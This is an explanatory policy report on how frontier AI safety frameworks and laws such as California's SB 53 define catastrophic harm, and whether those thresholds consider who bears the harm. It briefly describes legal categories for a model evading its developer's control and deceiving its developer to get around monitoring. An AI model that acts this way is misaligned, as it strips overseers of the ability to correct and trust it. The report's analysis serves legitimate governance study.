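# Who Is Harmed? Distribution in the Catastrophic Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI

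## What is a catastrophic risk threshold, and what can it assume about who is harmed?

A catastrophic risk threshold is the line that an AI company or a legislature draws between the most serious harms an AI model might cause and all lesser ones. In the United States, the threshold is usually more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers and regulators use these thresholds to decide which dangers a company must study, guard against and report. The numbers define how much harm counts as catastrophic, but not who is killed or injured or who bears the financial loss.

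The thresholds apply to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines the frontier by comparison with the most advanced models, so it moves as models improve. Lawmakers wanted something easier to measure and chose the amount of computation used in training. The cutoff is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in California, New York and Illinois (Maldonado, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*) and 10²⁵ in the European Union. California applies its strictest rules only to developers with revenue of $500 million or more.

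A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which severe dangers it tests its models for, which results would concern it, and what safeguards would follow. Companies first wrote these voluntarily, and at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 of them promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. State legislatures have since made frameworks a matter of law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), covers the three state laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine state bills, codes and voluntary schemes as they stood in June 2026. It found the same four duties in all of them: write a framework, publish it, assess the model's risks, and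 reduce those risks. They differ on which harms are grave enough to count.

### Three kinds of threshold

People in the field use the word "threshold" for several different things, and much confusion about who is protected starts there.

A harm threshold is a stated amount of harm, such as fifty casualties, above which an outcome counts as catastrophic or severe. The term describes an outcome in the world, not a particular model. The nearest standard term is "outcome-based threshold". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses it in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) for a list of intolerable outcomes together with scenarios in which a model could help cause them.

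A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model that triggers safeguards, whether or not any harm has occurred. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry once it can meaningfully help a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's staff test the model, and if it can give that help, the company must have robust safeguards in place before releasing it.

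A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a harm of a given size. Other industries have used such limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues report that US aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI version might require that a new model raise the chance of a cyberattack costing a given sum by no more than a given number of percentage points. Such a rule includes a harm threshold, because someone has to set the sum before anyone can estimate the chance of reaching it.

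California's definition of "catastrophic risk" falls between a harm threshold and a risk threshold. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) specifies the amount of harm precisely, but for likelihood it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", without giving a probability.

In practice, most companies rely on capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues think this is right for now, because estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, while testers can measure capabilities fairly well. They recommend that companies first define risk thresholds, then use them to work out the level of capability at which the risk would become too high, and make day-to-day decisions by testing for that level. The Frontier Model Forum likewise describes capability thresholds as the most common type and a workable compromise.

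Capability tests trigger the safeguards, but harm thresholds help determine which capabilities are tested. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It writes High and Critical capability thresholds only for "Tracked Categories", which must meet five criteria: the capability could plausibly lead to severe harm, a causal path to that harm is identifiable, testers can measure the capability, the danger is new compared with what existing tools allow, and the harm is immediate or beyond remedy. Even the looser "Research Categories", where the company is still working out how to measure a danger, must have the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm. If the worst plausible result of a capability is 300 deaths in one district, it fails the severity criterion, and no later test of any model will catch it under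 this framework because it has no capability threshold.

The laws follow a similar order, with the harm defined first and the capability thresholds set to match. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary of the act, quotes the duty on large developers to define thresholds for judging whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The developer chooses these thresholds, using the level of harm that the statute counts as catastrophic. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's act and the EU's code of practice, likewise starts with a scope that includes risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in losses from one incident, and then sets out tiers of model capability.

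Companies differ in how closely they tie capability thresholds to severe harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded assessment of company documents, gave OpenAI only partial credit for its definition of severe harm because it found no explicit link between that definition and the company's capability thresholds. Google DeepMind includes harm in its cyber threshold, which applies when a model gives enough help with attacks to add "expected harm at severe scale". Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

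Dangers outside the framework can still get attention. OpenAI states that its other safety measures deal with many harms below the severe level, and that it set the bar high so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size. Factors other than severity also affect which dangers the framework covers. OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion risks outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The Frontier Governance Framework includes a related category, "harmful manipulation", although OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory.

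A harm threshold could also have a more direct use, helping to decide whether the government may stop a model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had been circulating a draft federal bill in Congress, which leaked in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, under the draft, the government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the draft's wording on the preemption of state laws.

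### The choices inside one sentence

Take the common American formula: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For each incident *i*, let *d* be the number of people killed, *s* the number seriously injured and *L* the damage in dollars. The threshold is crossed when, for at least one incident,

*dᵢ + sᵢ > 50*  or  *Lᵢ > $1,000,000,000*.

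That is the whole rule for the size of the harm, and whoever adopts it has made several choices:

- Every person counts once. Age, health, income, nationality and membership of a group do not enter. Swap the victims for any other people in the same number and the result is the same. This is what makes the figure an aggregate count, a total that ignores which people bear the harm.
- Death and serious injury count alike. Fifty-one people with serious injuries who all survive are enough, and 50 dead are not.
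- Every dollar counts alike, whether it comes out of a bank's reserves or is the value of a family's only cow.
- Separate events are not added up. This is the single-incident rule. Two incidents with 40 deaths each remain two incidents with 40 deaths each.
- Nothing below the line counts. An incident with 50 casualties has the same standing as one with none. Above the line the size stops mattering too, so 51 and 51,000 get the same label.

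Choosing the word "or" also means that harm to people and damage in dollars are counted separately, so an incident that causes 45 deaths and $900 million in damage falls short on both.

The single-incident rule matters because many small losses can add up to a very large total. Anterola and colleagues measure cyber risk differently, as expected harm over a year. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then add up the results across types. They cite the FBI's figure for reported internet crime in 2024, which was $16.6 billion from 859,532 complaints. That total is more than sixteen times California's dollar figure, but the average loss was about $19,000 per complaint. Anterola and colleagues warn that their yearly sums and the statute's single-incident figure are different quantities.

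The people who draft thresholds could make each of these choices differently. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US oil and gas facilities, which have to meet stricter risk thresholds where vulnerable people are gathered, as in schools, hospitals and prisons. According to CSIS, the EU's list of serious AI incidents begins with death or serious harm to one person and includes violations of fundamental rights. The list governs what developers must report, which is somewhat different from defining a catastrophe, but it does not require a harm to be large in total before it counts as serious.

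Koessler and colleagues add that the choice of a criterion for acceptable risk may reflect an ethical viewpoint, which organisations rarely make explicit. In their reading, thresholds that limit risk draw most strongly on the principle of utility, which looks to outcomes and general welfare, though drafters can also build in fairness or rights. Drafters who set a 50-person threshold may still think distribution matters but that other laws deal with it better. Maldonado takes that position, arguing that discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data belong in rules on how people use AI, and that frontier laws should keep to exceptional risks.

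### Four meanings of concentrated harm

Concentrated harm is harm that falls mainly on one group or place, or on people who were already badly off. The term covers at least four situations, and a rule that addresses one may not address the others. Four hypothetical events illustrate the differences.

**Case A (small group).** An incident kills 45 of a settlement's 60 residents and injures nobody else. The death toll is small for a disaster, but it is three quarters of the community, and that share distinguishes the case. The harm is concentrated even if the residents are neither poor nor members of a minority.

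**Case B (poor region).** A cyberattack destroys $300 worth of property for each of 2 million people with incomes near $1,000 a year, for a total of $600 million. In dollars, the harm is spread very evenly across many people. Relative to income, it is concentrated, because each person loses about 30% of a year's income. The same loss would be 0.5% for someone earning $60,000 a year.

**Case C (accumulation).** One fault kills 5 patients from the same minority in each of 40 hospitals over a year, 200 in all. Each hospital has few deaths, and its staff may not notice a pattern. Someone has to combine the deaths from all the hospitals to see that the harm is large and that it keeps falling on the same minority. The deaths could be counted as one incident, because they share a cause, or as forty, because they happened in forty places on many dates.

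**Case D (uneven catastrophe).** An event kills 5,000 people, 4,000 of them from a group that is 8% of the population. Members of the group die at 46 times the rate of everybody else. The death toll is well past 50 casualties and reaches the thousands that OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires, so the event is large enough to count. The worry is that a company deciding where to put its safeguards would see no difference between this risk and a risk of 5,000 evenly spread deaths.

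Each case could have the same total harm but different victims. The 45 deaths could be scattered across a large city. Wealthy households could lose the $600 million. The 200 patients could come from every part of the population, still five to a hospital, and the 5,000 dead could include each group in proportion to its share of the population. A threshold based on an aggregate count must treat both versions of each case alike. The question is whether it should, or whether the difference in who is harmed is a reason to set the threshold elsewhere, write a different kind of rule, or leave the matter to other laws.

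## How do AI companies define the harm they are trying to prevent?

Most AI companies define the harm by its size and its cause. Of the nine companies in the table below, only OpenAI and xAI quantify the size in their main safety frameworks. The others use words such as "severe" or "catastrophic", or list the outcomes and kinds of misuse they want to prevent.

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic has published nine versions of its own since September 2023, and the newest, version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), but still used it to judge a new model in September. For Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and NVIDIA, the wording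 comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies by METR, a research organisation that introduced the idea of such frameworks. xAI's figure comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

| Framework | Version or date | Harm to be prevented | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | High or Critical capability |
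| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Includes more than 50 fatalities, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident | Capability tiers |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Devastation on a large scale, such as a death toll in the thousands or losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Dangerous capabilities, sorted into safety levels |
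| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, July 2026 | The most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Capability or usage thresholds |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, April 2026 | "Severe" harm, and a lower band of "significant" harm, with no figures | Critical and Tracked Capability Levels |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure | Scores on tests of model behaviour |
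| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | As of December 2025 | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams | Whether a model would "uniquely enable" a listed scenario |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | As of December 2025 | Harm from weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, with no figures | Capability rated from low to critical |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | As of December 2025 | "Severe public safety risks" | Critical Capability Thresholds |
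| Cohere, Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | As of December 2025 | Malware, child sexual exploitation, illegally discriminatory outputs, insecure code | Ratings of likelihood and severity; no capability threshold |
| NVIDIA, Frontier AI Risk Assessment | As of December 2025 | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, "unlawful discrimination at-scale" | A score for likelihood, severity and observability; no capability threshold |

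### OpenAI's two figures

OpenAI uses two definitions of harm. It published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026) and kept the Preparedness Framework as its basis for managing the most serious risks. The casualty figure in the Preparedness Framework is "thousands", meaning at least 2,000, which is at least 40 times the figure in the newer document. Its dollar figure is at least 200 times the newer one.

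Despite that gap, almost the same capabilities trigger action under both frameworks. The High threshold in the Preparedness Framework and Tier 2 of the Frontier Governance Framework describe, in nearly identical words, a model that helps novices create known biological or chemical threats. The Critical threshold and Tier 3 match just as closely, as do the levels for cyberattacks. Using one test for both definitions may be reasonable, since the same chemical weapon could kill 60 people or 6,000. But OpenAI adopted a casualty figure at least 40 times lower without visibly changing what its testers look for in these areas. New wording about who is harmed could have just as little effect unless the company also changed the capabilities it tests for.

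The newer figure also leaves out the serious injuries that California's law counts together with deaths. An attack that killed 45 people and seriously injured 500 would cross California's threshold but not OpenAI's. The omission may be loose drafting, because OpenAI introduces the figure with "including" and says elsewhere in the document that it covers catastrophic risks as California defines them.

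### Anthropic drops its number

Anthropic's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples, figures the company later removed. The definition also required that an AI model directly cause the devastation and that the devastation would not have happened without the model. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes and criticises this definition. By version 3.1, in April 2026, Anthropic was using "catastrophic risk" in "its plain meaning", according to a footnote that remains in version 3.4. The company addresses specific legal thresholds in separate compliance documents.

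Removing the number may have raised the threshold. In Case D, 5,000 people die, most of them from one small group. That death toll fits the 2023 example, but whether it fits the current wording is much less clear. An event of that size does not threaten human existence and might leave global systems intact, however badly it damaged the group. Without a figure to compare the death toll with, outsiders can no longer check whether the event qualifies.

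One part of the policy measures harm against a specific event, the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people. In version 3.1, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerned damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In version 3.4, the consequences need only be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic (2026) says on its page of past versions that it revised this threshold in May to better match the danger it has in mind. The revision lowered the amount of harm required and also changed the capability being tested. Testers now ask whether a model can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

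Anthropic released a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, shortly before California's act took effect. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control over them. For each category, the company ranks models in tiers of capability and explains its safeguards. Anthropic treats the framework as its legal compliance document and the Responsible Scaling Policy as its own view of best practice, which may go further than the law or differ from it.

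### What triggers action

OpenAI staff begin with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. They work out what the AI model would need to be able to do for that to happen, write this down as a capability threshold, and build tests for it. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

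In 2026, OpenAI's Astra became the first model to reach Critical. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had announced tighter security and more monitoring, citing early evidence about Astra and a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's stated grounds for the Critical designation were what Astra could do, and the company made these expensive decisions without needing to estimate how many casualties there would be or who they would be.

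Google's procedure has more steps:

1. Staff identify risks that could be severe or significant, and describe scenarios in which a model contributes to them.
2. They define the least a model must be able to do to cause severe harm in those scenarios. This is a Critical Capability Level.
3. They run "early warning evaluations", with alert thresholds set slightly below each critical level.
4. When a model sets off an alert, they assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response.
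5. A model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case before external release. This is an argument, open to review, that the company has reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level.

Under its framework, Google treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model reaches none of the levels. A model reaches the levels for weapons, manipulation and cyberattacks only if it adds expected harm on a severe scale. Testers therefore need some idea of how much harm is severe, but the framework gives no amount.

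Google's April 2026 version added Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. They cover only weapons and models that might undermine human control. Within those areas, a smaller disaster such as Case A, in which 45 of a settlement's 60 residents die, might fit this lower level. Cyberattacks have no such level, so the $600 million attack on a poor region in Case B would be covered only if it counted as severe.

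For each threshold, Anthropic's current policy lists what the company plans to do and, in a second column, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are mostly that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not lead to catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own, because pausing alone might just let less careful competitors move ahead. One of its thresholds depends partly on how people use a model, as it covers AI systems that organisations rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets. This is the clearest exception to the rule that capabilities trigger action, and it concerns a system's users rather than the people the system might hurt.

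Meta lists catastrophic outcomes, describes scenarios that could produce each one, and asks whether a model would enable a scenario that is not otherwise possible. If so, and if Meta cannot reduce the risk, it stops development. xAI uses test scores. Before releasing a model, xAI wants it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures it to lie. Microsoft and Amazon ask how much a model would help an attacker of a given skill.

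The figures for deaths and dollars are only loosely connected to these triggers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no company that had shown in advance that its thresholds and safeguards would keep risk within its stated limits.

### Attackers, targets and victims

The companies describe attackers in detail, as OpenAI does with its novice. Anthropic describes people with undergraduate science degrees and, for novel weapons, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Microsoft distinguishes low-skilled, medium-skilled and expert attackers. Testers need this detail because they have to know whose abilities the model might improve. But none of the definitions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon in the table distinguishes one group of victims from another. Meta's comes closest by mentioning scams that damage "individuals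 or corporations", but that covers nearly everybody.

Some thresholds also describe the target of an attack, which can affect who is protected even though they name no victim. One of Meta's cyber outcomes is the automated takeover of a large corporate network with up-to-date software and strong login protection. OpenAI's High level refers to "reasonably hardened targets", although a model can also reach it by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. A weaker model might fail to break into such a network but still be able to break into a rural clinic that runs old software. If testers look only at well-defended targets, people who depend on badly defended systems could face the danger before a model reaches any threshold. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, avoids this by including attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" in its threshold, provided they could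 cause critical damage.

Cohere and NVIDIA come closest to saying who is harmed. Both start from harms in particular domains and include harms short of catastrophe. Child sexual exploitation has an obvious class of victims, and discrimination by definition harms people because of their group. Case C, in which one fault kills 200 patients from the same minority across 40 hospitals, could fall under Cohere's category of illegally discriminatory outcomes without proof that 50 people died in one incident.

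Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks also have the weakest link between a named harm and a fixed response. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it compared, and these two were among the three exceptions. NVIDIA does set conditions for halting development, but METR found no conditions for halting development or deployment in Cohere's framework. Discrimination therefore appears only in the harm definitions of companies without capability thresholds.

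### Why only some risks qualify

The industry has given reasons for keeping the list short. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) names four features that make a risk suitable for these frameworks:

- **Added risk.** The model makes the harm more likely than existing tools such as search engines already do.
- **Size.** Many people could suffer severe harm, or the economic damage could reach tens of billions of dollars.
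- **Credibility.** There is a believable path from the model to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
- **Speed or permanence.** The harm could happen at once, or be impossible to reverse.

The list reflects the idea that companies usually learn from accidents but cannot do so if the first accident is a disaster. They then have to act on forecasts and sometimes hold a model back. Because this is costly, they reserve it for the worst cases. Anthropic and Google add that their other policies deal with other harms.

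This is a good argument for a separate procedure, but it supports some of the four features better than others. The deaths in Case A are as sudden and permanent as any in a larger disaster, and they are excluded only because there are too few of them. Case C is larger, with 200 deaths, but it unfolds over a year, so in theory somebody could notice and stop it after the first few hospitals. The Forum worries about harms that give too little warning, though, and a fault that kills five people in each hospital may give very little, so even a slow harm like this is easy to correct only if someone is adding up the cases.

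The Frontier Model Forum also observes that countries generally recognise these extreme dangers, while culture may shape how people see other AI risks. The same reasoning would favour a simple count of deaths, because governments can probably agree that 5,000 deaths are a catastrophe more easily than they can agree on which groups deserve extra protection. The Forum represents the companies that write the frameworks, so it has an interest in a short list of risks, but any drafter would find it hard to get agreement on which groups to protect.

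### How exact are the limits, and who chose them?

The most detailed check on these definitions is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), with reasons and quotations, and other researchers reviewed the scores for consistency.

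Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. One part of the study covered risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept. The researchers wanted companies to express this as a probability combined with a severity. Meta scored highest on this part with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%.

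OpenAI gives a figure of thousands of casualties but scored only 10% for combining severity with probability, because it does not make clear what chance of such an event it would accept. No company scored higher on that criterion. Meta gives no number of deaths but ranked first on risk tolerance overall, largely because it describes specific outcomes for each kind of risk. Such descriptions are relevant to distribution because they can include who is harmed, which a total alone does not show.

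The scores are based on published documents, so a company with good internal practice but vague public wording does badly. The researchers checked whether commitments were present without judging their quality. They also assessed versions from 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite and Google's latest update, and SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. For the question of who is harmed, the choice of criteria matters more than these limits. The study's examples of a well-defined tolerance are economic damage for cyber risks and a number of fatalities for chemical and biological ones. A company could fully meet that standard without mentioning how the deaths or losses are distributed.

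Kasirzadeh objects that Anthropic gave no rigorous reason for the figures in its 2023 policy, which set the line at thousands of deaths rather than 10,000 or 100,000, and at hundreds of billions of dollars rather than hundreds of millions. Without reasons, a developer could argue for a higher figure simply to put its own model in a lower risk class.

The companies have some precedent for their thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum cites Britain's National Risk Register, which calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. OpenAI's "thousands" is not far from that. But precedent doesn't explain why the companies' economic thresholds range from xAI's $1 billion to OpenAI's hundreds of billions. Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, but Kasirzadeh's complaint still stands, because it is a request for reasons rather than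 for a uniquely correct number. Anthropic's switch to the plain meaning of "catastrophic" doesn't answer the complaint, because it removes the figure that needed justifying but still leaves the company to decide what counts as catastrophic.

Kasirzadeh also criticises assessing one model at a time. Several models could each stay below a catastrophic threshold but together exceed it, and the effects of automation in many areas could add up even if no single system is dangerous. The Forum describes a related problem as "risk creep". If each developer asks only how much its own model adds to existing risk, many small increases can each be accepted and add up to a large risk. People exposed to many systems at once would bear more of that risk than a test of any one model would suggest.

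Kasirzadeh sees setting a threshold as partly a question of who has the authority to decide what a human life is worth. Kasirzadeh proposes that international working groups of ethicists, economists, AI researchers and policymakers justify and review the figures. One question for these groups is which ethical and economic principles should guide the valuation of lives in different regions. The Forum agrees that decisions about acceptable risk need "inclusive public discourse" and should not rest with developers alone. SaferAI's researchers looked for evidence that companies had sought outside or public guidance on how much risk to accept, and gave nearly every company a score of zero.

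## How do laws define catastrophic harm from AI?

A company can change its definition of catastrophic harm whenever it revises its framework, but only another act can change a definition in a statute. The state can also fine developers that neglect the duties attached to the statutory definition. The most widely copied definition in the United States comes from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. New York has since adopted the same definition, and Anthropic wants Congress to use it too. The European Union regulates the same kind of model but sets no casualty or dollar figure for catastrophe.

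### California's definition, clause by clause

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. The law defines catastrophic risk in one long sentence with a list of exclusions, and a risk must satisfy every clause to qualify.

The act's definition requires a "foreseeable and material risk" but does not define either adjective. The risk must come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk before anyone outside the company has used it, for instance because someone could steal it.

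The developer's activity must then "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the main cause. This is looser than Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which the model had to cause the devastation directly. If a group already has a laboratory and a plan, and a model supplies one difficult step, the developer may well have contributed materially, though the act does not specify how much help is enough.

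The act's threshold for harm to people is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The act defines "property" but not "serious injury", so a court might have to decide whether lasting psychological damage qualifies. The definition also has no geographical limit, so as worded it counts victims in Lagos the same as victims in Los Angeles.

The alternative is more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Property can be tangible or intangible, so it should include data and patents as well as buildings. A fall in the value of equity does not count. If an attack destroys $200 million worth of equipment and the victim's shares then lose $5 billion in value, the loss under the act is $200 million. Lost wages and medical bills are not obviously property either, although they are often the largest losses for people who own little.

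All of this must arise from "a single incident", but the act does not define "incident", so it is unclear whether the hospital deaths in Case C would count together.

Finally, the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of three things:

1. giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
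3. evading the control of its developer or user.

The second item is narrow. If criminals direct a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, humans are overseeing it, so the attack probably falls outside the definition however many people die. Most accidents also fall outside, because the listed crimes generally require intent. A badly designed tool that recommends the wrong dose of a drug has no intent to kill, so it could cause thousands of deaths without meeting the definition, unless the model has also evaded someone's control. Changing the threshold of 50 would therefore not affect whether the definition covers some of the largest harms.

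The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model of the kind SB 53 covers). It excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, which would include a lawful military operation. Harm from a model combined with other software is excluded too, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

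### What the definition sets in motion

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they approach ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the security of unreleased models. They must review the framework every year and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

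Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Like large developers, they must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they must report certain incidents. The penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large developers, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

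None of these duties stops a company from releasing a dangerous model. A developer that finds a catastrophic risk, describes it truthfully and follows its own framework has complied, unless the framework rules out the release. A misplaced threshold therefore does less harm than it would in a law that banned models. The harm is mainly that companies do not have to study or disclose some risks.

The threshold has a more direct effect on employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. It would not protect an engineer who reports that they expect a model to contribute to 30 deaths in one town, unless the company has also broken the act. That engineer would have to rely on California's general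 whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations.

Two less noticed provisions make the threshold hard to adjust. Cities and counties may not adopt their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the act cancels any they adopted from January 2025 onward, so a town that believed it was unusually exposed could not set a lower casualty figure. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the act's definitions every year, but its mandate covers only "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not "catastrophic risk".

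### An incident can have one victim

SB 53 has a second category, the critical safety incident, with a much lower bar. It covers four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it works), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
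- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

In the first and third of these, a single death or injury is enough, and the injury does not have to be serious. The developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Members of the public can also file reports.

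California's legislators therefore let a single victim trigger a legal duty, as long as the event suggested a failure of control. Whether an injury is reportable depends on its cause. If a frontier model works as its developer intended and one person dies after following its advice, the death is not reportable. A loss of control that destroyed $900 million worth of property but hurt nobody would not count as a catastrophe and, in most cases, would not be reportable either.

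The reports may not show much about who is hurt. The act requires each report to include a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. It does not require the number of victims or anything about them. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised, aggregated account of them each year. Someone inside the office could notice that similar incidents keep harming the same people, but outsiders would probably have no way to check.

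### From "mass casualties" to 50

The Californian figures began with SB 1047, a bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version listed harms that a model must not make significantly easier to cause. The list covered weapons that led to "mass casualties". It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by a model acting autonomously, if either did at least $500 million of damage.

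The later version in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) called these "critical harms" and let mass casualties qualify for every item on the list. It never put a number on the phrase. Three other features of that version have no counterpart in SB 53:

- It covered damage from a "series of cyberattacks", so several attacks could count together.
- It adjusted the dollar figure for inflation each year from 2026. SB 53's $1 billion is fixed, and with 3% inflation it would be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years.
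- It included other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity" to those listed.

The last of these could have mattered most for concentrated harm, because a lawyer could have used it to argue that the destruction of most of a small community was as grave as a larger number of scattered deaths. A court might have rejected that argument, but SB 53 has no clause under which to make it.

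SB 1047 was also stricter. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have required annual outside audits. These rules made the vagueness of "mass casualties" a real problem for developers, who could not have known in advance how many casualties would meet the threshold.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In the passages of his veto message that later legislative analyses reprint, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or involved critical decisions or sensitive data. He did not object to the harm figures in those passages. His criticism is at least closer to asking who might be hurt, though he did not put it that way.

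Wiener later introduced SB 53. Its July 2025 draft, as described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The staff explained that the high threshold captured "only the most dire situations".

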